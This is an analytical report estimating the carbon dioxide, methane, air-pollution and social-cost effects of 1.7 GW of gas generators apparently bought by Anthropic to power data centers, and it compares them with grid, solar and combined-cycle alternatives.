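In the most optimistic prominent estimate, the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues calculated in 2025 that AI could cut emissions from electricity, food and road transport by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They expected this to outweigh the emissions from AI's own power use. The International Energy Agency was more cautious that year, estimating that wide use of existing AI applications could save about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035. It warned that nothing currently ensures such use and that the real effect could be marginal.

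Oil and gas companies use AI too, and this could reverse the result. In August, *Greenpeace USA responds to report* (Carter, 2026) publicized a study by the Enabled Emissions Campaign in a Nature journal. The study proposes a method for estimating AI's net effect on the climate. Greenpeace says it shows that using AI to make fossil fuel companies more productive is a bigger climate threat than data centers. Both groups campaign against this use of AI, but they are right that an estimate that counts only the helpful uses of AI can't establish that AI reduces emissions overall.

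Even if Stern is right about AI in general, these generators may not be good for the climate. Anthropic would have to show that the extra computing they power leads to emissions cuts that would not happen otherwise. Many of the savings in the International Energy Agency's estimate come from specialized software for grids, buildings and factories, which needs far less computing than the most advanced chatbots. Claude might speed up research on batteries or cheaper clean power, and those gains could be large, but it might also help an oil company find more oil. Until someone measures both effects, possible savings elsewhere are a weak reason to discount the generators' emissions.

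## How much carbon dioxide and methane the generators would emit

As the main power supply for a full data center, Anthropic's generators would emit about 5.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year if they are engines, or about 6.6 million if they are turbines. As backup, they would emit less than a twentieth of that. Unburned methane would add to the warming by an amount that depends on the type of generator and the number of years over which the effects are counted.

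Engineers know most of the inputs to these estimates fairly well, but the running hours are still a guess.

### The calculation

A generator's CO2 emissions depend on how much gas it burns:

CO2 per year = capacity × hours in a year × capacity factor × heat rate × CO2 per unit of gas

The generators' capacity is 1.7 million kilowatts, and a year has 8,760 hours. A heat rate of 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour is reasonable for large engines. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses an emission factor of 53.06 kg of CO2 per million Btu of natural gas. A calculation for pure methane gives nearly the same figure, since a million Btu weighs about 19 kg and each kilogram produces 2.74 kg of CO2 when burned, for a total of about 52 kg. Pipeline gas emits slightly more because it also contains some heavier hydrocarbons.

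Multiplying the last two terms gives 0.45 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, or 0.45 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At full output all year, the generators would produce 14.9 million megawatt-hours and emit 6.7 million tonnes of CO2.

Manufacturers' brochures make generators look more efficient than this because they usually ignore the part of the fuel's energy that leaves as water vapor in the exhaust, which gas sellers and the EPA count. Using a brochure's heat rate with the EPA's factor therefore requires raising it by about 11%. Caterpillar, for example, advertises electrical efficiencies of roughly 43% to 45% for its large gas engines, which implies a heat rate below 8,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour before the adjustment. At 44% efficiency, the adjusted rate is about 8,600 Btu.

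The same correction applies to turbines. Solar Turbines, Caterpillar's turbine business, advertises an efficiency of about 35% for its Titan 130 and 39% for the larger Titan 250. These are simple-cycle turbines, which don't use their exhaust heat to make more electricity. After the correction, their heat rates are about 10,800 and 9,700 Btu per kilowatt-hour. A fleet figure of 10,500 Btu allows for hot weather, which makes turbines less efficient.

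| How the generators run | Capacity factor | CO2 a year, engines | CO2 a year, turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3% | 0.2 million tonnes | 0.25 million tonnes |
| Main supply to a data center still filling up | 60% | 4.0 million tonnes | 5.0 million tonnes |
| Main supply to a full data center | 80% | 5.4 million tonnes | 6.6 million tonnes |
| Close to full output all year | 90% | 6.0 million tonnes | 7.5 million tonnes |

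A capacity factor of 3% is equivalent to running at full power for about 260 hours a year. That leaves time for grid failures, testing, and some hours when the utility asks the data center to stop drawing power.

### Why the fleet won't run at full output

An off-grid fleet runs well below full output because some generators are being repaired or held as spares. Holbrook and colleagues give an example with 1,200 MW of generators for 1,000 MW of demand. At that ratio, the fleet would average 83% of capacity if the data center drew its full 1,000 MW all year. The actual average would be lower, because computers are sometimes idle and cooling takes less power in winter.

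Anthropic could get close to 90% only if something else, most likely the grid, provided the backup, so that nearly all the generators could run at once.

For a data center of a given size, adding spare generators that sit idle lowers the fleet's capacity factor but barely changes how much gas the site burns. The site burns more gas if operators keep extra engines running at part load, ready to take over from one that fails, because engines are less efficient at part load.

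### Methane from the exhaust

Natural gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than the CO2 it turns into when it burns. Some methane escapes before it reaches the generators, and some passes through them unburned.

Most large gas engines are lean-burn engines, which mix the gas with much more air than it needs to burn. The extra air keeps the flame cooler, which limits nitrogen oxides. But the flame dies out near the cylinder walls and in the narrow gaps around the piston, and the unburned gas there escapes in the exhaust, which is called methane slip. Turbines have very little slip because they burn gas in a continuous flame.

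The EPA has published very different factors for methane in exhaust. Its general factor for burning natural gas, which companies have long used in greenhouse gas reports, is 0.001 kg of methane per million Btu. That is far too low for a lean-burn engine, though it may suit a boiler. An EPA handbook from 2000 gives about 0.57 kg for lean-burn engines. In 2024 the agency adopted 0.522 kg for those in the oil and gas industry, drawing on exhaust measurements that Colorado State University researchers made at gas compressor stations.

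Under the 2024 emission factor, about 2.7% of the fuel escapes unburned. For Anthropic's generators at an 80% capacity factor, that is about 53,000 tonnes of methane a year. Under the general emission factor, the same engines would appear to emit about 100 tonnes. Readers of a future emissions report from Anthropic would need to know which factor the company used to interpret its methane figure.

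New engines may emit less unburned methane than the measured ones, which drove compressors and were not all recent models. This methane slip also tends to increase at low load, so it depends on how operators run the plant. The catalysts that remove carbon monoxide from engine exhaust remove little methane, which is much harder to break down.

### Methane from wells and pipelines

Some gas will leak before it reaches the generators, whichever type Anthropic bought. In 2018 a team led by Ramón Alvarez of the Environmental Defense Fund estimated that 2.3% of the gas produced in the US escapes between the well and the customer, about 60% more than the EPA's inventory showed at the time. Using aerial surveys, Evan Sherwin and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 3% escaped across six producing regions. The rate ranged from less than 1% to almost 10% by region and was highest in the New Mexico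 part of the Permian Basin.

The source of the gas could therefore matter a lot, and nobody outside the deal knows that either. Many of the leaking wells also produce oil, and how much of their methane should be attributed to the gas is debatable. At Alvarez's 2.3% leakage rate, supplying the engines would release about 45,000 tonnes of methane a year, and supplying the less efficient turbines would release about 56,000 tonnes.

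### Twenty years or a hundred

To add methane to CO2, scientists convert it into CO2-equivalent, the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming over a chosen period. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, counted a tonne of methane from fossil fuels as 29.8 tonnes of CO2 over 100 years and 82.5 tonnes over 20 years. The 20-year figure is higher because most methane breaks down within a couple of decades, whereas much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries.

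For generators at an 80% capacity factor, in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year:

| | Engines, 100 years | Engines, 20 years | Turbines, 100 years | Turbines, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Methane in the exhaust | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Methane from wells and pipelines | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Total | 8.3 | 13.5 | 8.3 | 11.3 |

Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding. The CO2 row assumes that all the fuel burns, which overstates the engines' CO2 by about 0.15 million tonnes. But the totals leave out emissions from the energy that companies use to process and pump the gas.

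Engines and turbines have about the same climate effect over 100 years, because the unburned methane that escapes from engines cancels out their higher efficiency. Over 20 years, turbines do less harm. If new engines released half as much methane as the measured ones, the two would be equal over 20 years, and engines would do less harm over 100. An estimate that counts only CO2 will therefore favor engines too much.

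Governments normally report the 100-year figure, but the 20-year figure is more useful for judging how much warming the generators would cause by the 2040s. Although both are valid, a critic who uses one will seem to contradict a company that uses the other. Methane makes up about 35% of the engines' total over 100 years and about 60% over 20 years.

### Comparisons with other emitters

US power plants emitted about 1,485 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, according to a Bloomberg analysis by Day and Chediak (2026), *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*. Anthropic's generators would emit 5.4 million tonnes, about 0.4% of that. The James H. Miller Jr. coal plant in Alabama, often the country's largest single emitter, releases very roughly 20 million tonnes in a typical year, almost four times as much as the generators.

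Anthropic's generators could emit nearly as much each year as the production of all the electricity Meta buys. Better Data Center Project puts Meta's latest annual emissions from that electricity at 5.9 million tonnes, before any credit for renewable energy.

### Bloomberg's estimate for planned gas plants

Day and Chediak published their analysis in August, before Anthropic agreed to the deal. They used a database kept by the research firm BloombergNEF that lists 99 proposed on-site gas plants with a total capacity of 126 GW. They assumed that each plant burns gas at the rate of a typical simple-cycle generator and runs at 60% to 100% of full output. They describe 60% as the industry average.

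At 60%, the plants would emit about 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year, raising US power-sector emissions by about 20%. At 100%, the increase could reach a third. Day and Chediak warn that developers probably won't build all the plants, because the rush for power has produced some phantom projects. The database includes projects backed by Anthropic, but the orders still belonged to OnePWR in August, and it isn't clear whether the total covers them.

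Their method is essentially the same as the formula above, so it is a useful check. Their total works out to 0.48 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, between the 0.45 for engines and the 0.56 for turbines. At that rate, 1.7 GW of generators would emit 4.3 million tonnes a year running at 60% of capacity and 7.2 million at full capacity.

Estimates for other projects give similar results when scaled down. Amazon's gas plant in West Texas has a permit to emit 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's new Texas AI data center could become the biggest CO2 polluter*. American permits normally use short tons, so this is about 30 million tonnes. Stand.earth's *Microsoft's annual pollution to skyrocket 44% from single off-grid gas-powered project* makes its own calculation for a West Virginia campus that Microsoft will share with other companies. Hürriyet Daily News'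 *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* uses Cleanview's list of about 60 planned data centers and assumptions it calls very conservative.

| Estimate | Capacity | Emissions a year | Same rate for 1.7 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and Chediak, at 60% | 126 GW | 318 million tonnes | 4.3 million tonnes |
| Amazon's permit, from TechRadar | 7.65 GW | 30 million tonnes | 6.7 million tonnes |
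| Stand.earth | 8 GW | 25.55 million tonnes | 5.4 million tonnes |
| Hürriyet Daily News | 97 GW | over 200 million tonnes | over 3.5 million tonnes |

Different assumptions about running hours probably explain most of the spread. Amazon's permit sets a maximum, so its figure is best compared with the one for Anthropic's generators at full output, which it matches.

Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts at least 74 gas plants planned for data centers, which could produce 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is about twice Bloomberg's lower total, even though the project counted fewer plants. Even if these are short tons, about 150 GW of engines would have to run at full power all year to emit that much CO2. The project may have counted larger plants, or the most that each plant could emit. Scaling its total down to Anthropic's generators would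 be a mistake without knowing the capacity behind it.

### The New York Times analysis

Yoder cites a New York Times analysis from 16 November as finding that the biggest US data centers emit about as much CO2 as countries like Bolivia or Denmark. The Times was almost certainly reporting a Harvard-led study published the same day in *Nature Sustainability*.

*The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici 2026), written by one of the study's authors, explains the method. The researchers had no official list of hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, so they compiled their own list of 403 and checked each one against satellite images. They then estimated how much electricity each used between May 2024 and April 2025, modeling several levels of use because they couldn't observe how hard the computers were working. They used EPA data to assign each data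 center a share of the emissions from power plants on its regional grid.

The study estimates total emissions of 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, with a range of 21 to 31 million. Edwards (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* that the data centers used 82 TWh of electricity in the central case. The last peer-reviewed estimate, based on 2018 data, was 10.5 million tonnes.

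Bloomberg's total is more than ten times larger than the Harvard team's because Day and Chediak estimated what planned gas plants would emit if developers built them, whereas the Harvard team estimated the emissions existing data centers had already caused, mostly by using grid electricity. The Harvard total can't include Anthropic's generators because the study period ended before the deal.

If the generators were the main supply to a full data center, they would produce about 15% as much electricity as those 403 data centers used, but emit about 21% as much CO2. Only 54% of the electricity in the study came from fossil fuels, while all of the generators' electricity would come from burning gas.

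### The nearest estimate for Anthropic

None of the main critics, including Climate Power, has published a CO2 figure for this purchase.

The closest estimate is from Better Data Center Project and covers all of Anthropic's US computing at identified sites. The project estimates that this computing will cause 17 to 38 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions in 2028, with a middle estimate of 32 million. The range reflects uncertainty about cooling needs and how heavily the computers will be used. The project added up Anthropic's contracts for specific sites, which total 5.9 to 9.6 GW, then estimated which power plants would meet the demand, including plants on the grid that would run more as a result. It expects gas to supply about 87% of the power and coal 11%.

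The project estimates that each megawatt-hour will cause an average of 1,033 to 1,076 pounds (0.47 to 0.49 tonnes) of CO2-equivalent emissions. At that rate, the 11.9 TWh from Anthropic's generators would cause 5.6 to 5.8 million tonnes. The engine calculation gives 5.4 million tonnes, and the coal in the project's mix could easily account for the difference.

The project's figure probably leaves out most of the methane. With methane slip and leaks included, Anthropic's engines would cause about 0.7 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour, counting warming over 100 years. That is well above the project's average, even though the average includes coal. If the figure does omit most of the methane, the project's estimate for Anthropic as a whole also understates the full climate effect.

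Adding the generators' 5.4 million tonnes to the project's 32 million could count some emissions twice. The project already includes about 2.5 GW of on-site gas, and Anthropic may install the OnePWR generators at some of those sites. If Anthropic installs them elsewhere, its total would be higher than the project estimated.

### The cost of the damage

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of all the future harm from emitting one more tonne of CO2, including deaths from heat, lost crops and damage from rising seas. In 2023 the EPA put it at $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020 and $230 for one emitted in 2030, both in 2020 dollars. The EPA used a discount rate of about 2%, so harm counts about 2% less for each year further in the future. Its separate value for methane is $2,400 for a tonne emitted in 2030.

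With the 2030 values, the 5.4 million tonnes of CO2 from engines at an 80% capacity factor would do about $1.2 billion of damage a year, and the methane would add about $240 million. The total of roughly $1.5 billion is about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than many American factories pay for electricity. In a little over two years, the damage would exceed the $3.4 billion Anthropic paid for the generators.

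Across the EPA's range of discount rates, the damage varies from about $0.9 billion a year at 2.5% to $2.4 billion at 1.5%.

Some critics say the estimate is too high, and others say it is too low. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the US and gave future harm much less weight, which brought the cost down to $7 a tonne or less. At $7, the generators' CO2 would do less than $40 million of damage a year. In 2025 the second Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using the social cost of carbon unless the law required it. Kevin Dayaratna of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the models are so sensitive to their assumptions that officials can get almost any result they want.

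Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, makes a similar criticism of the models, though he supports a tax on carbon. He says modelers have to choose important inputs with little evidence, so their results look far more precise than they are. Other economists think the EPA's figure is much too low. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated in 2024 that a tonne of CO2 does more than $1,000 of damage. At that rate, the generators' CO2 would do more than $5 billion of damage a year.

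Pindyck's criticism is a good reason not to take the $1.5 billion literally. The case for counting only American damage is much weaker here, because CO2 from these generators will do most of its harm outside the United States. Anthropic's legal purpose refers to the long-term benefit of humanity, so global damage is the fairer measure by the company's own standard.

### Which unknown matters most

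Emissions depend most on how many hours the generators run. Every estimate is about 27 times higher if they are the main power supply for a full data center than if they are only backup. Backup use is unlikely, so the more realistic range is 60% to 90% of maximum annual output, which for engines means 4.0 to 6.0 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

Within that range, methane is the next largest uncertainty. For engines at 80%, raising the leakage rate from 1% to 3% increases the 100-year total from 7.5 to 8.7 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Cutting methane slip to almost nothing would lower the total from 8.3 to 6.7 million tonnes. Choosing turbines instead of engines raises CO2 emissions by nearly a quarter but hardly changes the 100-year total.

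Carbon capture could also cut the fleet's CO2 emissions by about a quarter, if Anthropic took up OnePWR's plan for 500 MW of gas power with capture and the equipment caught 90% of the CO2 from that 500 MW. The equipment would use some energy itself, and it would not reduce methane leaks from wells and pipelines.

Total emissions depend as much on how many years the generators run as on how many hours they run each year. Engines running at an 80% capacity factor would emit about 21 million tonnes of CO2 if they provided bridge power for four years before going into reserve. Over 20 years, they would emit about 107 million tonnes.

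## Whether emissions would be lower without the purchase

Anthropic's generators could emit 5.4 million tonnes of CO2 a year, but the purchase does not necessarily add that much to the world's emissions. The addition depends on what would have happened otherwise:

added emissions = emissions with the purchase − emissions without it

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the purchase, so the two sides make different assumptions. If another company would have run the same generators as much, the purchase adds almost no emissions. If Anthropic would have built smaller data centers, the purchase adds the full 5.4 million tonnes. If Anthropic would have run the same data centers on other power, the effect depends on how much that power would have emitted.

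### The same generators with another owner

Anthropic at first planned only to buy electricity from OnePWR, so if OnePWR had found other funding for its order, the same generators might have powered the same data centers.

If Anthropic had not bought the generators, another buyer very probably would have. On Caterpillar's August earnings call, chief executive Joe Creed said the company was taking orders for late 2028 on large gas engines for round-the-clock power, and for later still on turbines (*2Q 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). He said that no customers were slowing down and that "they're asking us to give them more units" if Caterpillar could make them. Holbrook and colleagues count about 20 GW of binding orders for on-site AI power in the second quarter of 2026, which is roughly 1.7 GW every eight days.

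A different owner might have run the generators less. However, Creed said that data centers connected to the grid still mostly choose diesel engines for backup, so a buyer of gas engines probably wants them for daily use. Oil and gas companies are also waiting for Caterpillar's equipment, especially engines that burn gas to drive pipeline compressors.

Until about the end of 2028, the purchase mainly changes who burns the gas. This argument is weaker after that, because Caterpillar is tripling its capacity to make large engines. It announced the plan in April, with heavy investment from 2027 to 2029, according to Manufacturing Dive. Its order backlog for these engines had grown more than 3.5 times since January 2024. Barchart's *Caterpillar's Q1 Earnings Call* reports that Creed named power generation, especially for data centers, as the main reason for the expansion. Demand has kept growing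 since, and Owens (2026) reported in *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand* that the company's total backlog had reached $78 billion by the third quarter, almost double the figure a year earlier.

Anthropic's purchase can't have caused the April decision, which came five months before it. OnePWR's original order may have contributed, if it was for engines. An order of this size can affect whether a manufacturer adds capacity. Caterpillar stopped making a 10 MW gas engine in 2022 because too few people wanted it. It is now restoring about 1.5 GW of capacity for that engine, and Creed said the company made sure it had orders before deciding to restart.

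By taking 1.7 GW out of the queue, Anthropic makes other customers wait longer or go to another manufacturer. Once factories catch up, the number of generators they make will depend on how many customers want, including those who had to wait. Economists estimate the lasting effect of an extra purchase with a simple formula:

share added = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

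An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1%, ignoring the sign. Nobody has published these elasticities for gas generators, but illustrative values show that the result depends heavily on how long factories have had to expand. Suppose the demand elasticity is 0.5. While factories are full, the supply elasticity might be 0.1, which would make only 17% of the purchase additional, or about 0.9 million tonnes of CO2 a year. After several years of expansion, the supply elasticity might be 2, which would make 80% additional, or about 4.3 million tonnes a year.

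AI companies will pay very high prices for power, so few of them drop out when generators get more expensive. Manufacturers therefore meet a larger share of the purchase in the long run by building more generators. This makes the argument that someone else would have run these generators a good one for the next two or three years, but a poor one over twenty.

### The same data centers on other power

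Anthropic would still have wanted electricity if it had not bought the generators. The table compares alternative ways to supply 14.9 TWh, the most the generators could produce in a year. At a more realistic 80% capacity factor, every total would be a fifth lower.

| Power source | CO2 per megawatt-hour | CO2 from 14.9 TWh | Cost per megawatt-hour | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's generators, if engines | 0.45 tonnes | 6.7 million tonnes | about $95 | deliveries until about the end of 2028 |
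| Average US grid mix | 0.34 tonnes | 5.1 million tonnes | $65 to $85 | up to 7 years to connect |
| Grid plants that respond to new demand | 0.48 tonnes | 7.2 million tonnes | $65 to $85 | up to 7 years to connect |
| New combined-cycle gas plant | 0.35 tonnes | 5.2 million tonnes | about $60 | after 2030 |
| 44% solar with batteries, 56% gas | 0.25 tonnes | 3.8 million tonnes | about $93 | about 2 years |
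| 90% solar with batteries, 10% gas | 0.05 tonnes | 0.7 million tonnes | about $109 | about 2 years |

The costs are rough. Those for engines and combined-cycle plants assume gas at $4 per million Btu and a yearly charge of 10% of the construction cost. Construction costs $3.3 billion per gigawatt for the engine plant, as estimated earlier, and $2 billion per gigawatt for the combined-cycle plant. The $2 billion figure is the one used in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos 2026), a report for the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor (GEM). The grid prices are roughly what industrial customers paid in 2025, with Texas at the low end. The seven-year wait is the longest found in Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, and some sites wait much less.

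Using the grid's average mix understates the emissions from powering a new data center. Nuclear plants, wind farms and solar farms already produce nearly all they can, so gas and coal plants supply most of the extra power. If three quarters of the extra power came from combined-cycle plants, a tenth from simple-cycle turbines and the rest from coal, it would emit 0.48 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, close to Better Data Center Project's average for Anthropic's computing.

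The engines would then emit slightly less CO2 than the grid, but their total warming effect would be larger once methane is included. Measured by warming over 100 years, grid power would cause about 0.6 tonnes of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour, even with a 5% allowance for power line losses, compared with 0.7 for the engines. The difference comes from methane slip, which is unburned methane escaping from engines, because few large grid plants use engines.

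Over a decade, the comparison depends on what companies build to meet the new demand. Texas has added wind, solar and batteries quickly, which would make grid power cleaner than these figures suggest. But Martos counts 122 GW of gas capacity in development there, more than in any country other than the United States. Of that, 45 GW is not meant to power data centers directly.

A combined-cycle plant uses a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine. It turns about half of the fuel's energy into electricity. For the same power, Anthropic's engines would emit roughly 30% more CO2 than a combined-cycle plant, and about 60% more CO2-equivalent once methane is counted. At an 80% capacity factor, the plant would emit about 3 million tonnes less CO2-equivalent a year than the engines. The turbine shortage rules it out for 2028, but it could replace the engines later.

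*Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*, a December 2024 study by Kyle Baranko and colleagues at Stripe, Paces and Scale Microgrids, estimated that power from off-grid gas turbines would cost $86 per megawatt-hour, compared with $93 for a system with 44% solar and gas backup, and $109 for one with 90% solar. They also thought developers could build the systems with solar in about two years.

By their figures, 90% solar costs $23 more per megawatt-hour than gas alone. For a data center using 11.9 TWh a year, it would add about $270 million to the annual cost and avoid 4.8 million tonnes of CO2. That is $57 a tonne, a quarter of the EPA's estimate of the damage a tonne causes. The extra cost may be higher now, because Congress cut short the tax credits for solar in 2025, but even if it doubled, it would be less than the damage avoided.

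It is less certain whether anyone can build a solar and battery system at the size Anthropic needs. Holbrook and colleagues describe a data center in Sparks, Nevada, that runs on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It had power 99.2% of the time over seven months, which is too little for many data centers. Anthropic would need a system about a hundred times larger. Solar panels and batteries also deliver much less current into a short circuit than engines do, so ordinary circuit breakers may not trip. An off-grid site has to buy extra equipment to fix this.

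Gas engines help with both problems, and Anthropic already owns them. A mostly solar data center still needs enough backup to get through several cloudy days, which could mean nearly a full set of generators. If Anthropic added solar panels and batteries, as Amazon plans to in West Texas, and got 90% of its power from them, its generators would emit about half a million tonnes of CO2 a year instead of 5.4 million. Buying the generators doesn't rule out cleaner power, though Anthropic hasn't announced any.

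### Fewer or later data centers

Joshi and Greenpeace want the industry to build less, so they compare the purchase with a world in which these data centers don't exist and attribute all of the generators' emissions to the purchase. Critics also have a moral reason for this baseline, since nobody is responsible for any of the gas if every buyer can excuse itself by saying another company would have bought the generators.

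Defenders of the purchase assume that data centers will be built either way. They expect that if Anthropic held back, its rivals would serve the same customers with computers that also need power. This is plausible because hardly any company will give up a project over the price of electricity. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an AI company can earn back the cost of an on-site power plant with 20 days of revenue.

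The main defence of on-site gas is that it lets data centers open sooner. But a data center that opens sooner also starts emitting sooner, so the purchase adds emissions to the extent that this defence is true. If the generators let a full 1,360 MW data center open a month sooner, they add as much as 450,000 tonnes of CO2. For two years, the upper limit is almost 11 million tonnes.

If chips are scarcer than power, the generators would change where computing happens more than how much of it there is, because the chips meant for a delayed site would have gone to another data center and used electricity there. But power seems to be holding back many sites in the United States, which is why companies are buying their own generators. At least some of the computing and its emissions are therefore probably additional.

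### How long the generators might run

The longer Anthropic uses the generators, the less it matters that they were the fastest option in 2026. Holbrook and colleagues report that Caterpillar's example maintenance schedule includes a major overhaul after 80,000 hours, which an engine running 7,000 hours a year would reach in about 11 years. For Anthropic's generators, that would be around 2039. That would be a natural time to retire them, but an overhauled engine can run for many more years.

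Running an engine that Anthropic already owns would cost a little under $50 per megawatt-hour for fuel and upkeep, while grid power in Texas costs about $65. So even after a utility connected the site, Anthropic would save money by continuing to burn gas, unless gas prices rose or a permit limited the engines' operating hours. This is the strongest reason to doubt that on-site generation would be temporary.

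There are few past cases to learn from because little on-site gas power is old enough. In March, only 2 GW was operating at data centers worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). The best-known sites belong to Musk's companies. Holbrook and colleagues cite Colossus 1 in Memphis as a site that used gas as a bridge and then moved its generators into a backup role. The change may be incomplete, since Joshi wrote in May as if the site still burned a lot of gas. By contrast, Mississippi let turbines for Colossus 2 run in Southaven for up to 12 months as "temporary" units without an air permit, then in March 2026 approved a permanent plant there with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW.

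Even if Anthropic did switch the generators to backup use, the emissions might not end, because any generators it sold or moved would probably keep burning gas elsewhere.

Caterpillar expects to earn money from these engines for a long time. Creed told analysts that most of the growth in servicing round-the-clock power equipment would come after 2030, when the engines need overhauls.

### What carbon capture or hydrogen could change

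If Anthropic fitted carbon capture to every engine, total emissions would fall by about half, even with the usual 90% of exhaust CO2 captured. Assuming the equipment needed 12% more gas to run, the CO2 reaching the air would fall from 5.4 to about 0.6 million tonnes a year. Methane from the exhaust, wells and pipelines would rise slightly, to the equivalent of about 3.3 million tonnes of CO2 a year, measured by its warming over 100 years. The total would fall from 8.3 to 3.9 million tonnes.

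The federal tax credit for storing CO2, $85 a tonne, would be worth about $460 million a year to such a project. That may not cover the cost, because engine exhaust is only a few percent CO2 and separating it is expensive. Under Caterpillar's March plan with OnePWR and Vero3, Caterpillar was to lead the early engineering of the capture system, so the design was not yet finished. Nobody has captured most of the CO2 from a gas plant of this size.

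Burning hydrogen would cut emissions less. Caterpillar offers some large gas engines that can burn a blend with up to 25% hydrogen by volume. Hydrogen carries less than a third as much energy as the same volume of methane, so this blend would cut CO2 by only about 9%, or half a million tonnes a year. Most hydrogen today is made from natural gas, and making it that way without carbon capture would cancel the saving. Hydrogen made with solar or wind power avoids this, but most of the electricity's energy is lost in making and burning the hydrogen. Using that electricity directly in the data center would save far more gas.

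### One purchase among many

Martos reports that by mid-2026, US developers were planning 189 GW of gas power to supply data centers directly, nearly twice as much as six months earlier. In early 2024 the figure was 4 GW, according to Tech Newsday's *AI data centre boom drives surge in U.S. gas-powered infrastructure* (2026). GEM counts dedicated power plants as well as those behind the meter, which is partly why its total is higher than some others.

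Anthropic's 1.7 GW is 0.9% of GEM's total, but many of those projects will never be built. Compared with more certain projects, it is 2.3% of the 75 GW of firm orders that Holbrook and colleagues count, and equal to 10% of the 16.9 GW that GEM lists as under construction. More than half of GEM's data center projects have no named engine or turbine manufacturer, so many developers could have used OnePWR's place in the queue.

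Historically, about 30% of proposed US gas projects have started operating, according to Cleanview founder Michael Thomas in an Axios story quoted by Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects*. At that rate, developers would build about 57 GW of GEM's 189 GW. If those plants ran at 80% of full output and emitted 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, they would release about 160 million tonnes a year, 30 times as much as Anthropic's generators. The completion rate may be higher for data center projects, because their owners have more money and are in more of a hurry than most developers.

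The shortage of efficient turbines is also making the new plants dirtier. The capacity of engines planned for data centers more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW. If developers built all of them, choosing engines over combined-cycle plants would add about 32 million tonnes of CO2 a year, excluding methane.

If Anthropic alone had not bought its generators, other buyers would take most of them for the next few years. A rule that applied to every buyer, such as a requirement that new data centers get a minimum share of their electricity from clean sources, would prevent this. The argument that someone else would have burned the gas therefore casts doubt on how much one company can achieve alone, but not on the case for regulating all of them.

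## Effects on air quality near the generators

Unlike carbon dioxide, the other pollutants in the exhaust do much of their damage within a few hundred kilometres, so their effects depend on where Anthropic installs the generators and how it cleans the exhaust. The company has disclosed neither. The choice of exhaust controls alone could change nitrogen oxide emissions about fourteenfold.

### How engine exhaust harms people

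The heat inside an engine makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides (NOx). One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the lungs, aggravates asthma and probably causes some new cases in children.

Fuel that burns incompletely produces carbon monoxide, formaldehyde and other organic compounds. Carbon monoxide reduces how much oxygen blood can carry, but it rarely reaches dangerous levels outdoors. Formaldehyde irritates the eyes and throat and can cause cancer. ADEQ's *Permit 2168-AR-6*, an Arkansas air permit covering a gas-fired generator at an alumina refinery, also lists acrolein, which irritates the airways at much lower concentrations than formaldehyde does.

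Engines also emit PM2.5, particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres. These reach deep into the lungs, and years of exposure raise death rates from heart disease, stroke and lung cancer.

NOx also does harm downwind by helping to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and a free oxygen atom, which joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone. Nitric oxide then destroys ozone, so these reactions nearly cancel out on their own. But when organic compounds break down in the air, they help turn nitric oxide back into nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone, so ozone builds up. Fresh nitric oxide can lower ozone levels near the stacks, and the worst smog often forms well downwind on hot, still afternoons.

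Some of the nitrogen dioxide becomes nitric acid, which reacts with ammonia, mostly from farms, to form ammonium nitrate particles. These are PM2.5 too, and the wind can carry them hundreds of kilometres.

### The nitrogen oxide calculation

Federal engine limits are in grams per horsepower-hour, the work that one horsepower does in an hour, equal to 0.746 kilowatt-hours. EPA's *Table 1 to Subpart JJJJ of Part 60* sets the NOx limit for new lean-burn gas engines at 1.0 gram, and that was still the rule in May 2026. At full output all year, engines that just met it would emit about 20,000 tonnes:

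14.9 billion kilowatt-hours ÷ 0.746 = 20 billion horsepower-hours

20 billion horsepower-hours × 1.0 gram = 20,000 tonnes of NOx

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) can cut an engine's nitrogen oxide emissions to about 0.07 grams per horsepower-hour. At that rate, 1.7 GW of generators would emit 1,400 tonnes a year running constantly at full output. At an 80% capacity factor, they would emit 1,100 tonnes a year with SCR and 16,000 tonnes without it.

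The table gives emissions of the main pollutants at full output, in tonnes a year.

| Pollutant | Without catalysts | With catalysts |
|---|---|---|
| NOx | 20,000 | 1,400 |
| Carbon monoxide | 40,000 | 2,800 |
| Organic compounds, except methane and formaldehyde | 14,000 | 7,000 |
| Formaldehyde | 3,000 | 300 |
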